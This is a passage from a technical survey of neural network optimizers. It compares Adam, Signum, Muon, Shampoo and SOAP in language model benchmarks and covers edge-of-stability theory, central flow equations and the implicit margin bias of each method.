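Orvieto and Gower trained over 1,300 language models for *In Search of Adam's Secret Sauce*. Signum was faster than SGD but consistently worse than Adam, even after they tuned momentum, clipping and learning rates. Setting Adam's two decay rates equal barely hurt its performance, so it still beat Signum. This implies that the second moment helps even when it covers the same past steps as the momentum.

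### Four optimizers under the same conditions

Eschenhagen and colleagues ran the most controlled comparison, covering both Adam and Shampoo. They had split Shampoo's update into Muon's update and two correction matrices, and wanted to know whether those corrections help as Adam's do. They trained two language models with the Llama 3 architecture, with 320 million and 1.5 billion parameters, on web text. The standard budgets were 3.2 billion and 22 billion tokens, and one set of runs used eight times the smaller budget.

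All the optimizers shared one codebase and differed only in how they transformed the momentum. To keep approximations from affecting the result, the team recomputed Shampoo's preconditioner at every step and computed Muon's polar factor with an exact decomposition. They used the matrix methods only on the hidden weight matrices and rescaled each layer's step to the length of Adam's. For each optimizer and setting, they searched over the learning rate and decay rates, widening the search until the best value had worse values on both sides. They then repeated the best configuration with ten random seeds.

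The table gives the average final perplexity on held-out text. Perplexity is the exponential of the average loss per token, so a value of 25 means the model is as uncertain as if it were choosing among 25 equally likely tokens.

| Parameters | Token budget | Batch | Signum | AdamW | Muon | Shampoo, −1/4 | Shampoo, −1/2 | KL-Shampoo |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 320M | 1× | 64 | 29.19 | 27.09 | 25.89 | 25.84 | 25.20 | 25.29 |
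| 320M | 1× | 256 | 31.38 | 27.74 | 25.68 | 25.36 | 25.26 | 24.95 |
| 320M | 8× | 256 | 21.50 | 20.93 | 20.67 | 20.62 | 20.52 | 20.33 |
| 1.5B | 1× | 256 | 16.96 | 15.96 | 15.11 | 15.03 | 14.85 | 14.96 |

AdamW beat Signum in every row, as Orvieto and Gower found, and every version of Shampoo matched or beat Muon. Taking logarithms of the values in the second row converts them to losses and separates the effects of normalization and adaptation.

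| Norm | Without a second moment | With a second moment | Gain from the second moment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Largest entry | Signum, 3.446 | AdamW, 3.323 | 0.123 |
| Spectral | Muon, 3.246 | KL-Shampoo, 3.217 | 0.029 |
| Gain from the spectral norm | 0.200 | 0.106 | |

Changing the norm lowered the loss more than adding a second moment did. The second moment also helped much less when the step already balanced the singular values. Comparing AdamW with Muon, as many benchmarks do, mixes the two effects, because Muon uses the better norm but has no second moment. The difference between AdamW and Muon was 0.077, well below the 0.200 between Signum and Muon.

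These numbers depend on the batch size. Signum and AdamW did better with batches of 64, while Muon and KL-Shampoo did better with 256. With each method at its better batch size, the gain from Adam's second moment falls from 0.123 to 0.075, and Muon's gain over Signum falls from 0.200 to 0.128. Sign descent's better results with small batches don't contradict the full-batch results of Kunstner and colleagues, who compared runs after similar numbers of steps. With a fixed number of tokens, a batch four times larger allows only a quarter as many steps.

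Muon's row in the comparison also contains some adaptation, because its step length comes from Adam. This mattered little, since Muon reached 25.68 with Adam's step length and 25.70 in the same setting with the Moonshot scaling rule, which needs no second moment. Jordan's original rule gave 25.96.

The gaps shrank as the budget or the model grew. KL-Shampoo led AdamW by 2.79 points of perplexity in the second row, by 0.60 with eight times as many tokens, and by 1.00 on the larger model. Its lead over Muon fell from 0.73 to 0.34 with the larger budget and to 0.15 on the larger model. The order of the methods stayed mostly the same, so a small experiment can show which optimizer will win but will overstate its lead. Some of the smaller differences are within the noise. With the larger token budget, the −1/4 version of Shampoo averaged 20.62 and Muon averaged 20.67, but two of the ten Shampoo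 runs were much worse than the others.

Eschenhagen and colleagues used one dataset, one architecture and one learning rate schedule, and they did not fully tune weight decay. Their results concern progress per token rather than per hour, and recomputing an eigendecomposition at every step would slow most training runs considerably.

### Which parts of Shampoo help

In the same setup, the team removed parts of Shampoo one at a time. KL-Shampoo reached 24.95. Preconditioning only with R, the factor built from GᵀG, gave 25.42, and preconditioning only with L gave 26.08, which is worse than Muon. For a single example, GᵀG is a multiple of aaᵀ, where a is the layer's input, so R mainly reflects how the inputs are correlated. Benzing had argued that removing those correlations was the useful part of K-FAC, and R alone doing better than L alone agrees with this. But both one-sided versions did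 worse than KL-Shampoo, although one-sided Shampoo has better regret bounds. Those bounds also cannot explain why the input side mattered more, because transposing the weight matrix swaps L and R.

Shampoo helped only on weight matrices. Applying it to the vector parameters as well raised perplexity from 25.26 to 25.64, and applying Shampoo to the embeddings and output layer raised it to 25.46. On two image classifiers, flattening each weight matrix into one long vector, which turns Shampoo into full-matrix Adam, did worse than ordinary Shampoo. Reshaping four-dimensional convolution filters into matrices worked better than preconditioning all four dimensions separately.

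These results undermine the original motivation for Shampoo as a substitute for full-matrix AdaGrad, because if that motivation were right, full-matrix AdaGrad should have done better than Shampoo. Eschenhagen and colleagues conclude that Shampoo's benefit comes from treating weights as matrices.

A variant related to SOAP, which corrects Shampoo's eigenvalues, did not help either. It reached 25.72 without grafting and 26.07 with it, against 25.26 for ordinary Shampoo with the −1/2 exponent. Many earlier benchmarks had left out Shampoo on the assumption that SOAP was better.

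### Flat singular values and good training

Frans (2025), in *What really matters in matrix-whitening optimizers?*, found that SOAP made the most progress per step after separate searches over learning rate, weight decay and both decay rates for each method. SOAP also kept its lead when the settings changed. The singular values of Muon's updates were almost all equal, while SOAP's differed by a factor of about 2 to 3 and Adam's by about 12. If the aim were to imitate steepest descent under the spectral norm, which makes all the singular values equal, Muon would have been the best of the three.

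Frans then compared three pairs of optimizers. The two optimizers in each pair apply the same change of coordinates or the same orthogonalization, but one uses only signs and the other divides by the square root of a running second moment.

| Signs only | With a running second moment | Where the second moment acts |
|---|---|---|
| Signum | Adam | Original coordinates |
| SPlus | SOAP | Coordinates from Shampoo's eigenvectors |
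| Muon | AdaMuon | Original coordinates, after orthogonalization |

The version with a second moment performed better in all three pairs. AdaMuon's lead over Muon was almost as large as Muon's lead over Adam. Frans's estimate of the adaptation effect, relative to normalization, is higher than that of Eschenhagen and colleagues, who found that KL-Shampoo gained 0.029 over Muon and Muon gained 0.077 over AdamW. The methods differ, so the two ratios need not agree, but both studies found that a step with perfectly equal singular values can be improved.

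AdaMuon's second moment helped even though it acts in the original coordinates, not along the singular directions that orthogonalization has just balanced. Frans suggests that the second moment sets a trust region by shortening steps where the gradient is unreliable, and that this need not happen in the same coordinates as the normalization. The experiments do not show whether the unreliability comes from mini-batch noise or from parameters that oscillate during training. Mini-batch noise cannot be the whole explanation, because RMSProp also beat sign descent in the full-batch test by Eschenhagen and colleagues.

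### One small constant

Differences this small can depend on details that papers often mention only in an appendix. For example, Shampoo adds a constant ε to the eigenvalues of L and R before taking roots, to avoid dividing by zero. Eschenhagen and colleagues first used the default of 10⁻¹² and then searched for the best value.

| Method, 320M parameters, batch 256 | Default version | Tuned ε, or exact polar factor |
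|---|---|---|
| Shampoo, −1/4 | 26.13 | 25.36 |
| Shampoo, −1/2 | 25.46 | 25.26 |
| Muon | 26.08 (Newton-Schulz) | 25.68 (exact) |

The −1/4 version was slightly worse than Muon with the default ε and clearly better with the tuned ε. Tuning ε lowered its loss by 0.030, as much as the difference between Muon and KL-Shampoo. Using the exact polar factor lowered Muon's loss by 0.015, whereas Du and Su had found that more accurate orthogonalization made little difference in their pretraining runs.

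A constant ε of 10⁻¹² can be too large for Shampoo, because L and R contain squared gradients, which can be smaller still. Suppose a layer's gradient has singular values of 3 × 10⁻⁷ and 1 × 10⁻⁷, and Shampoo uses only the current gradient. The −1/4 version divides each singular value σ by √(σ² + ε). With ε = 0, both become 1. With ε = 10⁻¹², they become 0.29 and 0.10. Their ratio is then 2.9, close to the original 3, so Shampoo has nearly stopped preconditioning. Grafting hides this failure by restoring the step's length. For the −1/4 version with batches of 64, the search over ε went as low as 10⁻³³.

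The decay rate for Shampoo's factors L and R also needed separate tuning. Its best value was typically much smaller than the best one for AdamW's second moment, so the preconditioner worked best when the weight on old gradients shrank quickly.

### Disputes over benchmarks

Shampoo's reputation owes much to AlgoPerf, a competition that measures how long a training algorithm takes to reach a target result on several tasks with fixed hardware. *Purifying Shampoo* credits Shampoo's success there with reviving interest in optimizers that use Kronecker factors. Modoranu, Zmushko and colleagues note in *DASH* that a variant of Shampoo won, but they also describe Shampoo's slowdown as significant and propose a faster implementation. The competition's results include the time spent computing the preconditioner, which token counts leave out. However, the competition compares whole algorithms, including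 their schedules and tuning, so a win cannot show whether the matrix, the fixed length or the tuning was responsible.

Benchmarks on language models have ranked the same optimizers differently. Eschenhagen and colleagues recount that Wen and colleagues preferred Muon for small token budgets and SOAP for larger ones, while Semenov and colleagues found SOAP best up to 210 million parameters but behind both AdamW and Muon above that. Tuning explains part of such differences. Wen and colleagues' *Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them* compares eleven optimizers on models with up to 1.2 billion parameters. In one example from its slides, changing AdamW's warmup, batch size and clipping threshold lowered its validation loss from 3.298 to 3.263. This gain of 0.035 is larger than many published gains from a new optimizer.

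The optimizer track of Keller Jordan's modded-nanogpt benchmark tries to limit this problem by fixing the data and the architecture, a GPT with 124 million parameters. Participants may change only the optimizer, its schedules and settings, and the initialization. The winner reaches a validation loss of 3.28 in the fewest steps, with no limit on time. Entries must beat the target by a statistical margin, so a lucky random seed is not enough. Jordan's baselines of April 2026, as copied in *Leaderboard*, a shared log for AI agents working on the track, were 3,500 steps for Muon and 5,625 for AdamW. A second Muon run, with the learning rate and weight decay both 20 percent lower, needed 3,600.

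Within weeks, tuning and small modifications had removed hundreds of steps. Prime Intellect's *Autonomous AI research for nanogpt speedrun* (2026) describes letting two AI coding agents work on the track for two weeks and about 10,000 runs. Their best result was 2,930 steps, against a human record of 2,990. It used a modified Muon, SOAP for some of the matrices, and many changes to schedules and settings. The agents struggled to find new ideas, and they did not always retune the learning rate before trying a new optimizer. Prime Intellect suspects that this lack of retuning led them to abandon some promising methods too early, such as Shampoo and SOAP.

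In June 2026 an exchange over the benchmark's record raised the same difficulty, because one numerical setting changed Shampoo's result. An optimizer's score on this track therefore reflects one set of choices, and a poor score may mean only that nobody had found the right constant yet.

### Larger models and a different task

Khona and colleagues compared AdamW, Muon and SOAP at a scale closer to commercial training. Their models had 8, 30 and 72 billion parameters, though the two larger ones used only 3 and 8 billion per token, and were trained on datasets of one and three trillion tokens. To keep step length from confounding the comparison, the researchers matched the root-mean-square size of the updates across optimizers when they transferred learning rates. Muon and SOAP consistently beat AdamW. With batches of up to 100 million tokens, they kept their quality while AdamW's declined,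 and the version of SOAP with KL-Shampoo's factors did slightly better than Muon. Since the update sizes matched, the advantage over AdamW most likely comes from the direction of the steps.

The advantage did not carry over to distillation, in which a student model learns to match the predictions of a larger teacher. Ghita and Desai (2026), in *Do Pretraining Optimizer Gains Transfer to KL Distillation?*, trained students with 0.6 to 32 billion parameters for 1,683 steps each, starting from models that already followed instructions. AdamW generally matched the teacher best. Muon and SOAP were close to it on the smallest student but behind it on the students with 4 and 14 billion parameters, where SOAP also took two to three times as long to train. The ranking of two simplified versions of Shampoo reversed between the smallest student and the next larger one.

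The training recipes may partly explain this. Ghita and Desai also applied Muon and Shampoo to the embeddings and output layers. Eschenhagen and colleagues found that using Shampoo on those layers made training worse, and Jordan recommends AdamW for them. The runs were also short, and a student that starts close to its goal may not need the large weight changes that pretraining requires.

### The missing normalized SGD runs

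Among these studies, only the two by Kunstner and colleagues clearly include plain normalized gradient descent in their experiments. The 2023 study used small language models and tuned the method's learning rate for every batch size, but fixed its momentum. The 2024 study compared it with the other methods mainly on the last layer of a small transformer, again with a tuned constant learning rate. In both studies it did better than gradient descent and worse than sign descent, at least when the gradients were exact.

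None of these studies compared a well-tuned normalized gradient method with Adam, Muon and Shampoo on a large language model. Such a test would tune the method's learning rate and momentum, average gradients before normalizing, and normalize each layer separately. It is missing from the experiments by Eschenhagen and colleagues, Khona and colleagues, and Ghita and Desai, and from Frans's three pairs, the list of eleven optimizers, and the comparison of Muon with SGD on a 1.34-billion-parameter model.

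The code Eschenhagen and colleagues used could produce such a run with almost no changes. If ε is far larger than the eigenvalues of L and R, both preconditioners become multiples of the identity, and grafting then gives each layer's update the direction of its momentum and the length of Adam's step. Tuning that version as carefully as the others would show how much of Muon's and Shampoo's advantage remains over a layerwise normalized step of the same length.

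## Curvature and step size in full-batch training

Adam, Muon and normalized SGD, unlike K-FAC, do not estimate curvature, but curvature still affects how far they move once their steps start to overshoot. This effect is easiest to see without mini-batch noise, first on a quadratic loss and then in networks trained on the full dataset at every step.

### The stability limit

Let the loss be hx²/2, with one parameter x and curvature h. The gradient is hx, so gradient descent gives

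x_new = (1 − ηh)x

On the quadratic hx²/2 with h > 0, gradient descent multiplies x by 1 − ηh at each step, so it converges only if η < 2/h. For h = 100 the limit is 0.02. At each step x changes sign and shrinks by 10 percent if η = 0.019, or grows by 10 percent if η = 0.021. With many parameters, the same rule applies along each eigenvector of the Hessian, so the largest eigenvalue, which papers on this subject call the sharpness, sets the limit. Momentum that uses a running average of gradients with decay rate θ raises the limit to (2 + 2θ)/((1 − θ)h), or 38/h at θ = 0.9.

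### Normalized gradient descent bounces at the limit

On the same loss, normalized gradient descent moves x by η toward the minimum, whatever the gradient's length. Once x is closer than η, it jumps across the minimum and then jumps back. In the symmetric case it alternates between +η/2 and −η/2, where the gradient has length hη/2. A normalized step equals a gradient descent step with learning rate η/‖g‖, and here this effective learning rate is

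η/(hη/2) = 2/h

With h = 100 and η = 0.01, x bounces between ±0.005, the gradient has length 0.5, and the effective rate is 0.02. With h = 25, the gradient has length 0.125 and the effective rate is 0.08. Both rates equal the stability limit 2/h. The method never computes h, but h determines the gradient's length and therefore the effective rate.

In general the two points are Cη and −(1 − C)η for some C between 0 and 1. The two gradient lengths still average hη/2, so η divided by the average length is 2/h for every C. *Understanding Gradient Descent on Edge of Stability in Deep Learning* (Arora, Li and Panigrahi, 2022) proves that on a quadratic with many parameters and a single steepest direction, the iterates line up with that direction and bounce back and forth along it, unless their component along it becomes exactly zero.

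Normalized gradient descent therefore adapts only to the largest curvature. On the loss (100a² + b²)/2 with η = 0.01, suppose a bounces between ±0.005 and b has fallen to 0.1. Each step then removes about 2 percent of b, the same rate as gradient descent at its stability limit, so reducing b a hundredfold takes about 230 steps.

### Neural networks at the edge of stability

Cohen, Kaur and colleagues (2021), in *Gradient Descent on Neural Networks Typically Occurs at the Edge of Stability*, tracked the sharpness while training networks with full-batch gradient descent. The sharpness tended to rise as long as training was stable. When they trained an image classifier with extremely small steps, it rose from 6.3 to 2,227.6. Nobody has fully explained this rise.

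With practical learning rates η, the sharpness soon reached 2/η. The parameters then began to oscillate along the steepest direction and the loss jumped, but training did not diverge. The sharpness stayed at or slightly above 2/η, and the loss kept falling over longer periods. When Cohen and colleagues cut the learning rate from 2/200 to 2/300 during a run, the sharpness started rising again until it reached the new limit of 300. A small enough η avoids this regime, but in one of their examples training then took 3,700 steps instead of 1,000.

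The convergence proofs for SGD and normalized SGD treat the smoothness constant L as fixed in advance. In these runs, however, the step size η determined the network's final curvature.

Arora and colleagues use the loss (1 + x²)y² to illustrate why training doesn't diverge. Every point with y = 0 is a minimum, and the curvature across this valley is 2(1 + x²), which is smallest at x = 0. The slope in x is 2xy², which has the same sign on both sides of the valley, so x moves steadily toward 0 while y bounces back and forth. Larger bounces move x faster, until the curvature falls below 2/η and the bouncing dies down. In 2023 Alex Damian and colleagues showed that this happens for general losses. A displacement y along the steepest direction adds ½y²∇S to the gradient, where S is the sharpness, so oscillating also performs gradient descent on S.

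Normalized gradient descent drifts in the same way. With η = 0.1 and x = 1, y bounces between ±0.05 and x falls by 0.0025 per step. Arora and colleagues proved a general version for very small η. The method first follows the path of gradient descent with infinitely small steps until it is within a distance of order η of a connected set of minima. It then bounces across this set while sliding along it toward lower sharpness. It slides a distance of order η² per step, so the drift takes about 1/η² steps to matter. The proof also adds occasional tiny random perturbations, though their experiments worked without them.

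### Adaptive methods

If the preconditioner D stayed fixed, preconditioned gradient descent would have the same stability limit as gradient descent, but applied to the eigenvalues of DH instead of those of the Hessian H. Adam changes D at every step, so it was not obvious that such a limit would apply. Cohen, Ghorbani and colleagues measured the largest eigenvalue of DH during full-batch training with Adam in *Adaptive Gradient Methods at the Edge of Stability* (2022). At β₁ = 0.9, it settled near 38/η on a fully connected network, a convolutional network and two residual networks. On the fully connected network, they tested eight adaptive methods, including RMSProp, AdaGrad and AMSGrad, and the eigenvalue settled at or just above each method's own limit.

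Unlike gradient descent, Adam can remain where the sharpness is well above 2/η, because oscillations in a sharp region enlarge the gradients, which raises v and shortens the steps. The largest eigenvalue of the Hessian itself therefore usually kept rising during Adam's runs, especially when the learning rate was small or v averaged squared gradients over few steps.

### Central flows

*Understanding Optimization in Deep Learning with Central Flows* (Cohen, Damian and colleagues, 2024) derives equations for the training path with the oscillations averaged out. When only one direction oscillates, the average gradient is ∇L(w) + ½σ²∇S(w), where L is the loss, S is the sharpness, w is the averaged position and σ² is the variance of the oscillation. The variance takes the value that keeps the sharpness at the stability limit.

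They first treat a version of RMSProp that keeps one running average v of the squared gradient length for all parameters. With β₂ = 0 this is normalized gradient descent. At the limit, the effective learning rate η/√v equals 2/S, so the averaged path obeys

dw/dt = −(2/S) [∇L + ½σ²∇S]

The learning rate η now appears only inside σ². For normalized gradient descent, σ² is about η²/4, the square of the bounce distance η/2. A larger η affects step length only indirectly, by strengthening the pull toward low sharpness, where 2/S is larger and the method can take longer steps.

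RMSProp proper needs two equations, in which squares, roots and divisions apply to each coordinate separately:

dw/dt = −(η/√v) [∇L + ½∇⟨Σ, H⟩]

dv/dt = ((1 − β₂)/β₂) [(∇L)² + (4v/η²) diag(Σ) − v]

Σ is the covariance matrix of the oscillations, and ⟨Σ, H⟩ measures the curvature along the directions in which the parameters oscillate. The first equation describes preconditioned descent on the loss plus a penalty on that curvature. In the second, v tracks the squared gradient plus the amount the oscillations add to it. Three conditions determine Σ. It is positive semidefinite, it keeps the eigenvalues of DH from exceeding 2/η, and it is nonzero only along directions that have reached this limit.

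### What RMSProp's denominators converge to

In the experiments, v usually settled to a value that depends only on the current weights. Let p_i = √v_i/η, so that 1/p_i is the effective learning rate of coordinate i. Cohen and colleagues showed that the settled values minimize

Σ p_i + (1/η²) Σ (∂L/∂w_i)²/p_i

over all p for which 2 diag(p) − H has no negative eigenvalue, which is the stability condition. If H is diagonal with positive entries h_i, the solution is easy to find. The effective learning rate of coordinate i is the smaller of 2/h_i and η/|∂L/∂w_i|. While the slope is large, the coordinate moves by η per step, as in sign descent. Once the slope is small, the coordinate uses its own stability limit.

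The table gives effective learning rates for a quadratic with curvatures 100 and 1, at points where the slopes are small. In the rotated case, the steep direction is (1, 1) and the flat one is (1, −1).

| Method | Steep direction | Flat direction |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient descent at its limit | 0.02 | 0.02 |
| Normalized gradient descent, bouncing | 0.02 | 0.02 |
| RMSProp, curvature along the axes | 0.02 | 2 |
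| RMSProp, rotated curvature | 0.02 | 0.02 |
| Newton's method | 0.01 | 1 |

RMSProp is a hundred times faster than the normalized method in the flat direction when the curvature lines up with the coordinate axes, but no faster in the rotated case. Balles and Hennig found a similar dependence on the axes for sign descent. If p could be a full matrix and the slopes were negligible, the solution would be H/2, which gives Newton's direction.

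When a method oscillates at its stability limit, its running average of squared gradients comes to reflect the curvature, because the method visits both sides of a valley and the gradients there are larger when the valley is steeper. At a fixed point, the second moment of the gradients does not measure curvature, as the examples for AdaGrad showed.

### Tests of the equations

Cohen and colleagues ran each optimizer and its averaged equation from the same starting point on six small architectures, including a residual network, a transformer and a recurrent network. They trained on a subset of CIFAR-10 or a synthetic sorting task. The two sets of weights generally stayed close, while an equation that ignored the oscillations followed a different path. The averaged equations also predicted the size of the oscillations and the smoothed loss curves. They were less accurate with large learning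 rates, cross-entropy loss and activation functions with kinks, such as ReLU. The derivations are informal, so the evidence for the equations is their agreement with these experiments. For RMSProp, the agreement should also fail as β₂ approaches zero, because the derivation assumes that the preconditioner changes slowly.

Deleting the curvature penalty from the equations tests whether steering toward lower curvature matters. For RMSProp, the altered path entered sharper regions, where it took shorter steps and reduced the loss more slowly. For the single-average version, the altered path was faster at first and slower later. The penalty's effect is compatible with the rising curvature in Adam's runs, since the penalty lowers curvature relative to a path without oscillations, and the network's tendency to sharpen can still outweigh it.

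They also compared RMSProp's settled preconditioner with a single learning rate of 2/S at the same points along RMSProp's path. The preconditioner usually gave a faster initial decrease in the loss, but did so less often when η was small. Since 2/S is the average effective rate of normalized gradient descent, this is close to a direct comparison of preconditioning with normalization. It measures only the speed at each point, not which method would have reached better points.

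Two later papers extend this approach. *Edge Flow* (2026) reproduces the loss spikes and sharpness oscillations that central flows average out, and *A Rod Flow Model for Adam at the Edge of Stability* (2026) covers Adam.

### Limits under other norms

Sign descent and Muon normalize their steps in non-Euclidean norms, so they need a different measure of sharpness. Islamov and colleagues define it as the maximum of dᵀHd over steps d of norm one. They show that a normalized step lowers the loss exactly when the average curvature along it, measured in the same norm, is below 2‖g‖†/η. For the loss ½‖W‖_F² with a 2 × 2 matrix W, the sharpness in the spectral norm is 2. If both singular directions alternate between ±η/2, the nuclear norm of the gradient is η, so the limit 2‖g‖†/η is also 2.

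In full-batch runs on small networks, this generalized sharpness rose to the limit and stayed at or slightly above it for both sign descent and normalized spectral descent (Muon without momentum). In separate tests of the unnormalized versions on CIFAR-10, the ordinary sharpness stayed well below the threshold. Computing the generalized sharpness exactly is intractable for the largest-entry norm, so the reported values come from a search that can underestimate it.

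In these norms, gradient descent can still converge from many starting points when η exceeds 2/S. Ordinary gradient descent on a quadratic diverges from almost every starting point above this limit. Zaika and Shumaylov (2026), in *Non-Euclidean Gradient Descent Has Many Edges of Stability*, proved that the same is true in another norm for all quadratics only if the norm's unit ball is an ellipsoid, as it is for a fixed preconditioner. In one of their two-dimensional examples, the first limit is η = 4/3, but about a third of the starting directions still lead to convergence when η is between 4/3 and 2. They assume smooth norms and leave the dual norm in the step, so the result does not directly cover sign descent or Muon.

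### Muon above the threshold

In *Muon Operates Beyond the Edge of Stability*, Čović, Lipshitz and colleagues (2026) applied the test for adaptive methods to Muon, including its momentum and approximate Newton-Schulz iteration. They derived the preconditioner D that turns each layer's momentum into Muon's update, and computed the largest eigenvalue of DH. Earlier theory for momentum with a fixed preconditioner gives the threshold as (2 + 2μ)/η, where μ is Muon's momentum decay rate, or 3.8/η at μ = 0.9. The factor 1 − μ is absent because Muon sums gradients instead of averaging them.

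Čović and colleagues trained a fully connected network with five hidden layers of width 200 on a subset of CIFAR-10 with 200 images per class, using the full training set at every step. With Muon, the largest eigenvalue of DH stayed above the threshold at both learning rates they tried, yet the loss did not diverge. In the same setup, the eigenvalue for Adam oscillated around its threshold, and the one for RMSProp stayed slightly above its own. After the loss had converged, the ordinary sharpness fell rapidly with Muon but leveled off with Adam and RMSProp. The researchers suspect that Muon's updates are poorly aligned with the eigenvectors of DH, but they did not test this, and they leave Muon's true stability limit open.

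The one-parameter example suggests another reason. For normalized gradient descent without momentum, D is 1/‖g‖, so DH equals 1/|x|. If x bounces between 0.1η and −0.9η, DH alternates between 10/η and 1.1/η and averages 5.6/η. This average is nearly three times the threshold of 2/η, yet the bouncing never grows. The threshold assumes that D stays nearly constant from step to step, which isn't true of a method that normalizes each step afresh. Muon's D likewise depends only on the current momentum, and it is largest in the directions where the momentum is weak. An eigenvalue above the threshold is therefore a poor sign of instability. This also fits the results of Islamov and colleagues, who found a limit for spectral descent when they measured curvature in the spectral norm.

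### Mini-batches and large models

Mini-batch noise can make the effective learning rate nearly independent of the curvature. With h = 100 and η = 0.01, the gradient length of the bouncing method settles at 0.5, which gives an effective learning rate of 0.02. If every gradient also carries normal noise with standard deviation 10, the average length is about 8, and the effective learning rate is about 0.0012. Reducing the curvature to 25 would barely change this rate, because the gradient's length now comes mostly from the noise.

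Cohen and colleagues reported in 2021 that when real networks are trained with SGD, the sharpness does not level off at any particular value, although it still depends on the learning rate and batch size. In the 2022 experiments, adaptive methods showed similar effects in mini-batch training to those in full-batch training, including on translation transformers, and the effects became clearer as the batches grew. The central flow equations do not cover noise or momentum, and Cohen and colleagues do not know whether any deterministic equation describes the average path of SGD. They argue that full-batch theory is still useful for designing optimizers because, as Kunstner and colleagues found, the advantage of adaptive methods over SGD grows with the batch size.

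None of these papers tests its account on a large language model. Solving the central flow equations requires repeatedly computing the top eigenvectors of the preconditioned Hessian and third derivatives of the loss, which is feasible only for small networks. The closest model in the spectral descent and Muon experiments is a transformer that Islamov and colleagues trained on Tiny Shakespeare, a small collection of Shakespeare's text.

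## Which solution each optimizer converges to

An optimizer affects which solution training reaches and how fast. Large networks can usually fit their training data perfectly with many different settings of the weights, and these settings can produce different predictions on new examples. Researchers call an optimizer's tendency to reach one kind of solution its implicit bias. They understand it best for linear classifiers, where they can often identify the final solution exactly.

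### Margins

Let x₁, …, x_n now be data points with labels y_i of +1 or −1, and let w be the weights of a classifier that predicts the sign of ⟨w, x⟩. The data are linearly separable if some w classifies every point correctly, so that each score z_i = y_i⟨w, x_i⟩ is positive. The loss is the average of either e^(−z_i) or log(1 + e^(−z_i)), which are nearly equal when z_i is large.

No finite w minimizes this loss. Once every score is positive, doubling w doubles the scores and lowers the loss, so the weights grow without bound. The predictions depend only on the direction of w, so we compare optimizers by the direction that w approaches.

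The margin of w under a norm is the smallest score w gives any data point, divided by ‖w‖. Under the Euclidean norm, it is the distance from the decision boundary to the nearest data point. Suppose the only data point is x = (3, 1), with label +1.

| Direction of w | Euclidean margin | Margin under the maximum norm |
|---|---|---|
| (3, 1) | 3.16 | 3.33 |
| (1, 1) | 2.83 | 4 |

The gradient in this example is always a negative multiple of (3, 1), so gradient descent from zero moves along (3, 1). Sign descent changes both weights equally, so it moves along (1, 1). The direction (3, 1) has the largest possible margin under the ℓ2 norm, and (1, 1) has the largest under the ℓ∞ norm.

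### Same solution, different speed

Soudry, Hoffer and colleagues proved in *The Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent on Separable Data* (2017) that gradient descent approaches the direction with the largest Euclidean margin on any separable dataset. The margin converges at a rate of only about 1/log T because the gradient shrinks along with the loss.

In the example, suppose w starts at (−1, 3), which is perpendicular to x, and the loss is e^(−z) with η = 0.1. Each step of gradient descent increases z by e^(−z), so after T steps z is about log T. After a million steps z is only 13.8, and w is still 36 degrees away from the direction of (3, 1). Normalized gradient descent with the same η moves w by 0.1 along x at every step and is within 2 degrees of that direction after 1,000 steps. Gradient descent would need about 10¹³⁷ steps to get that close.

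Nacson, Lee and colleagues proved a convergence rate of log T/√T for gradient descent with learning rates that compensate for the shrinking gradient, in *Convergence of Gradient Descent on Separable Data* (2018). In 2021 Ziwei Ji and Matus Telgarsky improved this to 1/T for normalized gradient descent with a constant learning rate, and a special form of momentum improves it to about 1/T². Normalization therefore makes gradient descent converge much faster on separable data, to the same solution.

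### How the norm determines the margin

Changing the norm of the step does change the solution, and a short argument shows why. Take the loss f = average of e^(−z_i), start at w = 0, and use normalized steps under any norm. Let γ be the largest margin under that norm, and let u be a vector of size one that attains it. The negative gradient is the average of e^(−z_i) y_i x_i, and y_i⟨u, x_i⟩ is at least γ for every i, so

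‖∇f‖† ≥ ⟨−∇f, u⟩ ≥ γf

To first order, a normalized step lowers the loss by η‖∇f‖†. It therefore multiplies f by at most 1 − ηγ + Cη², where C depends on the size of the data. After T steps,

f ≤ exp(−γ Ση + C Ση²)

The example with the smallest score contributes e^(−z_min)/n to f, so z_min is at least γΣη − CΣη² − log n. The weights have moved at most Ση, and dividing by this length gives

margin of w ≥ γ − (C Ση² + log n)/Ση

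With a learning rate of 1/√t, the two sums are about log T and 2√T, so the margin approaches γ like log T/√T.

*Implicit bias of Normalized Steepest Descent in Multiclass Classification* (Fan, Schmidt and Thrampoulidis, 2025) proves the same rate for cross-entropy loss with multiple classes. Sign descent maximizes the margin under the maximum norm, and spectral descent, which is Muon without momentum, maximizes it under the spectral norm. A revised version, *Implicit Bias of Spectral Descent and Muon on Multiclass Separable Data*, also covers Muon itself, with an exact polar factor. If the weights are a single vector, Muon converges to the direction (3, 1), as normalized gradient descent does.

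The three methods can converge in different directions even with a single data point. If the data point is the earlier matrix G = [[2, 1], [1, 2]] and its score is ⟨W, G⟩, normalized gradient descent converges in the direction of G, sign descent in the direction of the all-ones matrix, and Muon in the direction of the identity.

### Adam and its constant ε

*The Implicit Bias of Adam on Separable Data* (Zhang, Zou and Cao, 2024) proves that full-batch Adam also reaches the largest margin under the maximum norm. The proof sets ε to zero and assumes that β₁ ≤ β₂, that no entry of the first gradient is zero, and that the learning rate shrinks to zero while its sum grows without limit. As the learning rate shrinks, so does the relative change in the gradient between steps. The running averages m and v therefore approach g and g², m/√v approaches sign(g), and Adam approaches sign descent. The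 best rate in the theorem is T^(−1/3), up to a logarithmic factor, with a learning rate proportional to t^(−2/3).

With a fixed positive ε, Adam turns into gradient descent with momentum once the gradients fall far below ε. *Does Momentum Change the Implicit Regularization on Separable Data?* (2021) shows that it then reaches the largest Euclidean margin rather than the largest maximum-norm margin. *On the Two Faces of Adam in Separable Linear Classification* (Fan and Szepesvári, 2026) shows that, with a learning rate proportional to 1/√t, the updates start to resemble gradient descent after on the order of (log(1/ε))² steps. The number of steps the classifier needs to reach a fixed Euclidean margin larger than that of the maximum-norm solutions grows like a power of 1/ε.

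The delay is so long because the weights already have a norm of order log(1/ε), which then grows only logarithmically under gradient descent. In simulations with ε = 10⁻¹¹, 83 percent of the gap in Euclidean margin remained after Adam's updates had become almost proportional to the gradient. The solution without ε is therefore probably the better guide to where Adam ends up in a run of ordinary length.

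Mini-batches can also change which solution Adam converges to. *Implicit Bias of Per-sample Adam on Separable Data* (2025) constructs datasets on which Adam with one example per step converges to the solution with the largest Euclidean margin, even without ε. Signum converges to the solution with the largest margin in the maximum norm at every batch size.

### Muon with five rounds of Newton-Schulz

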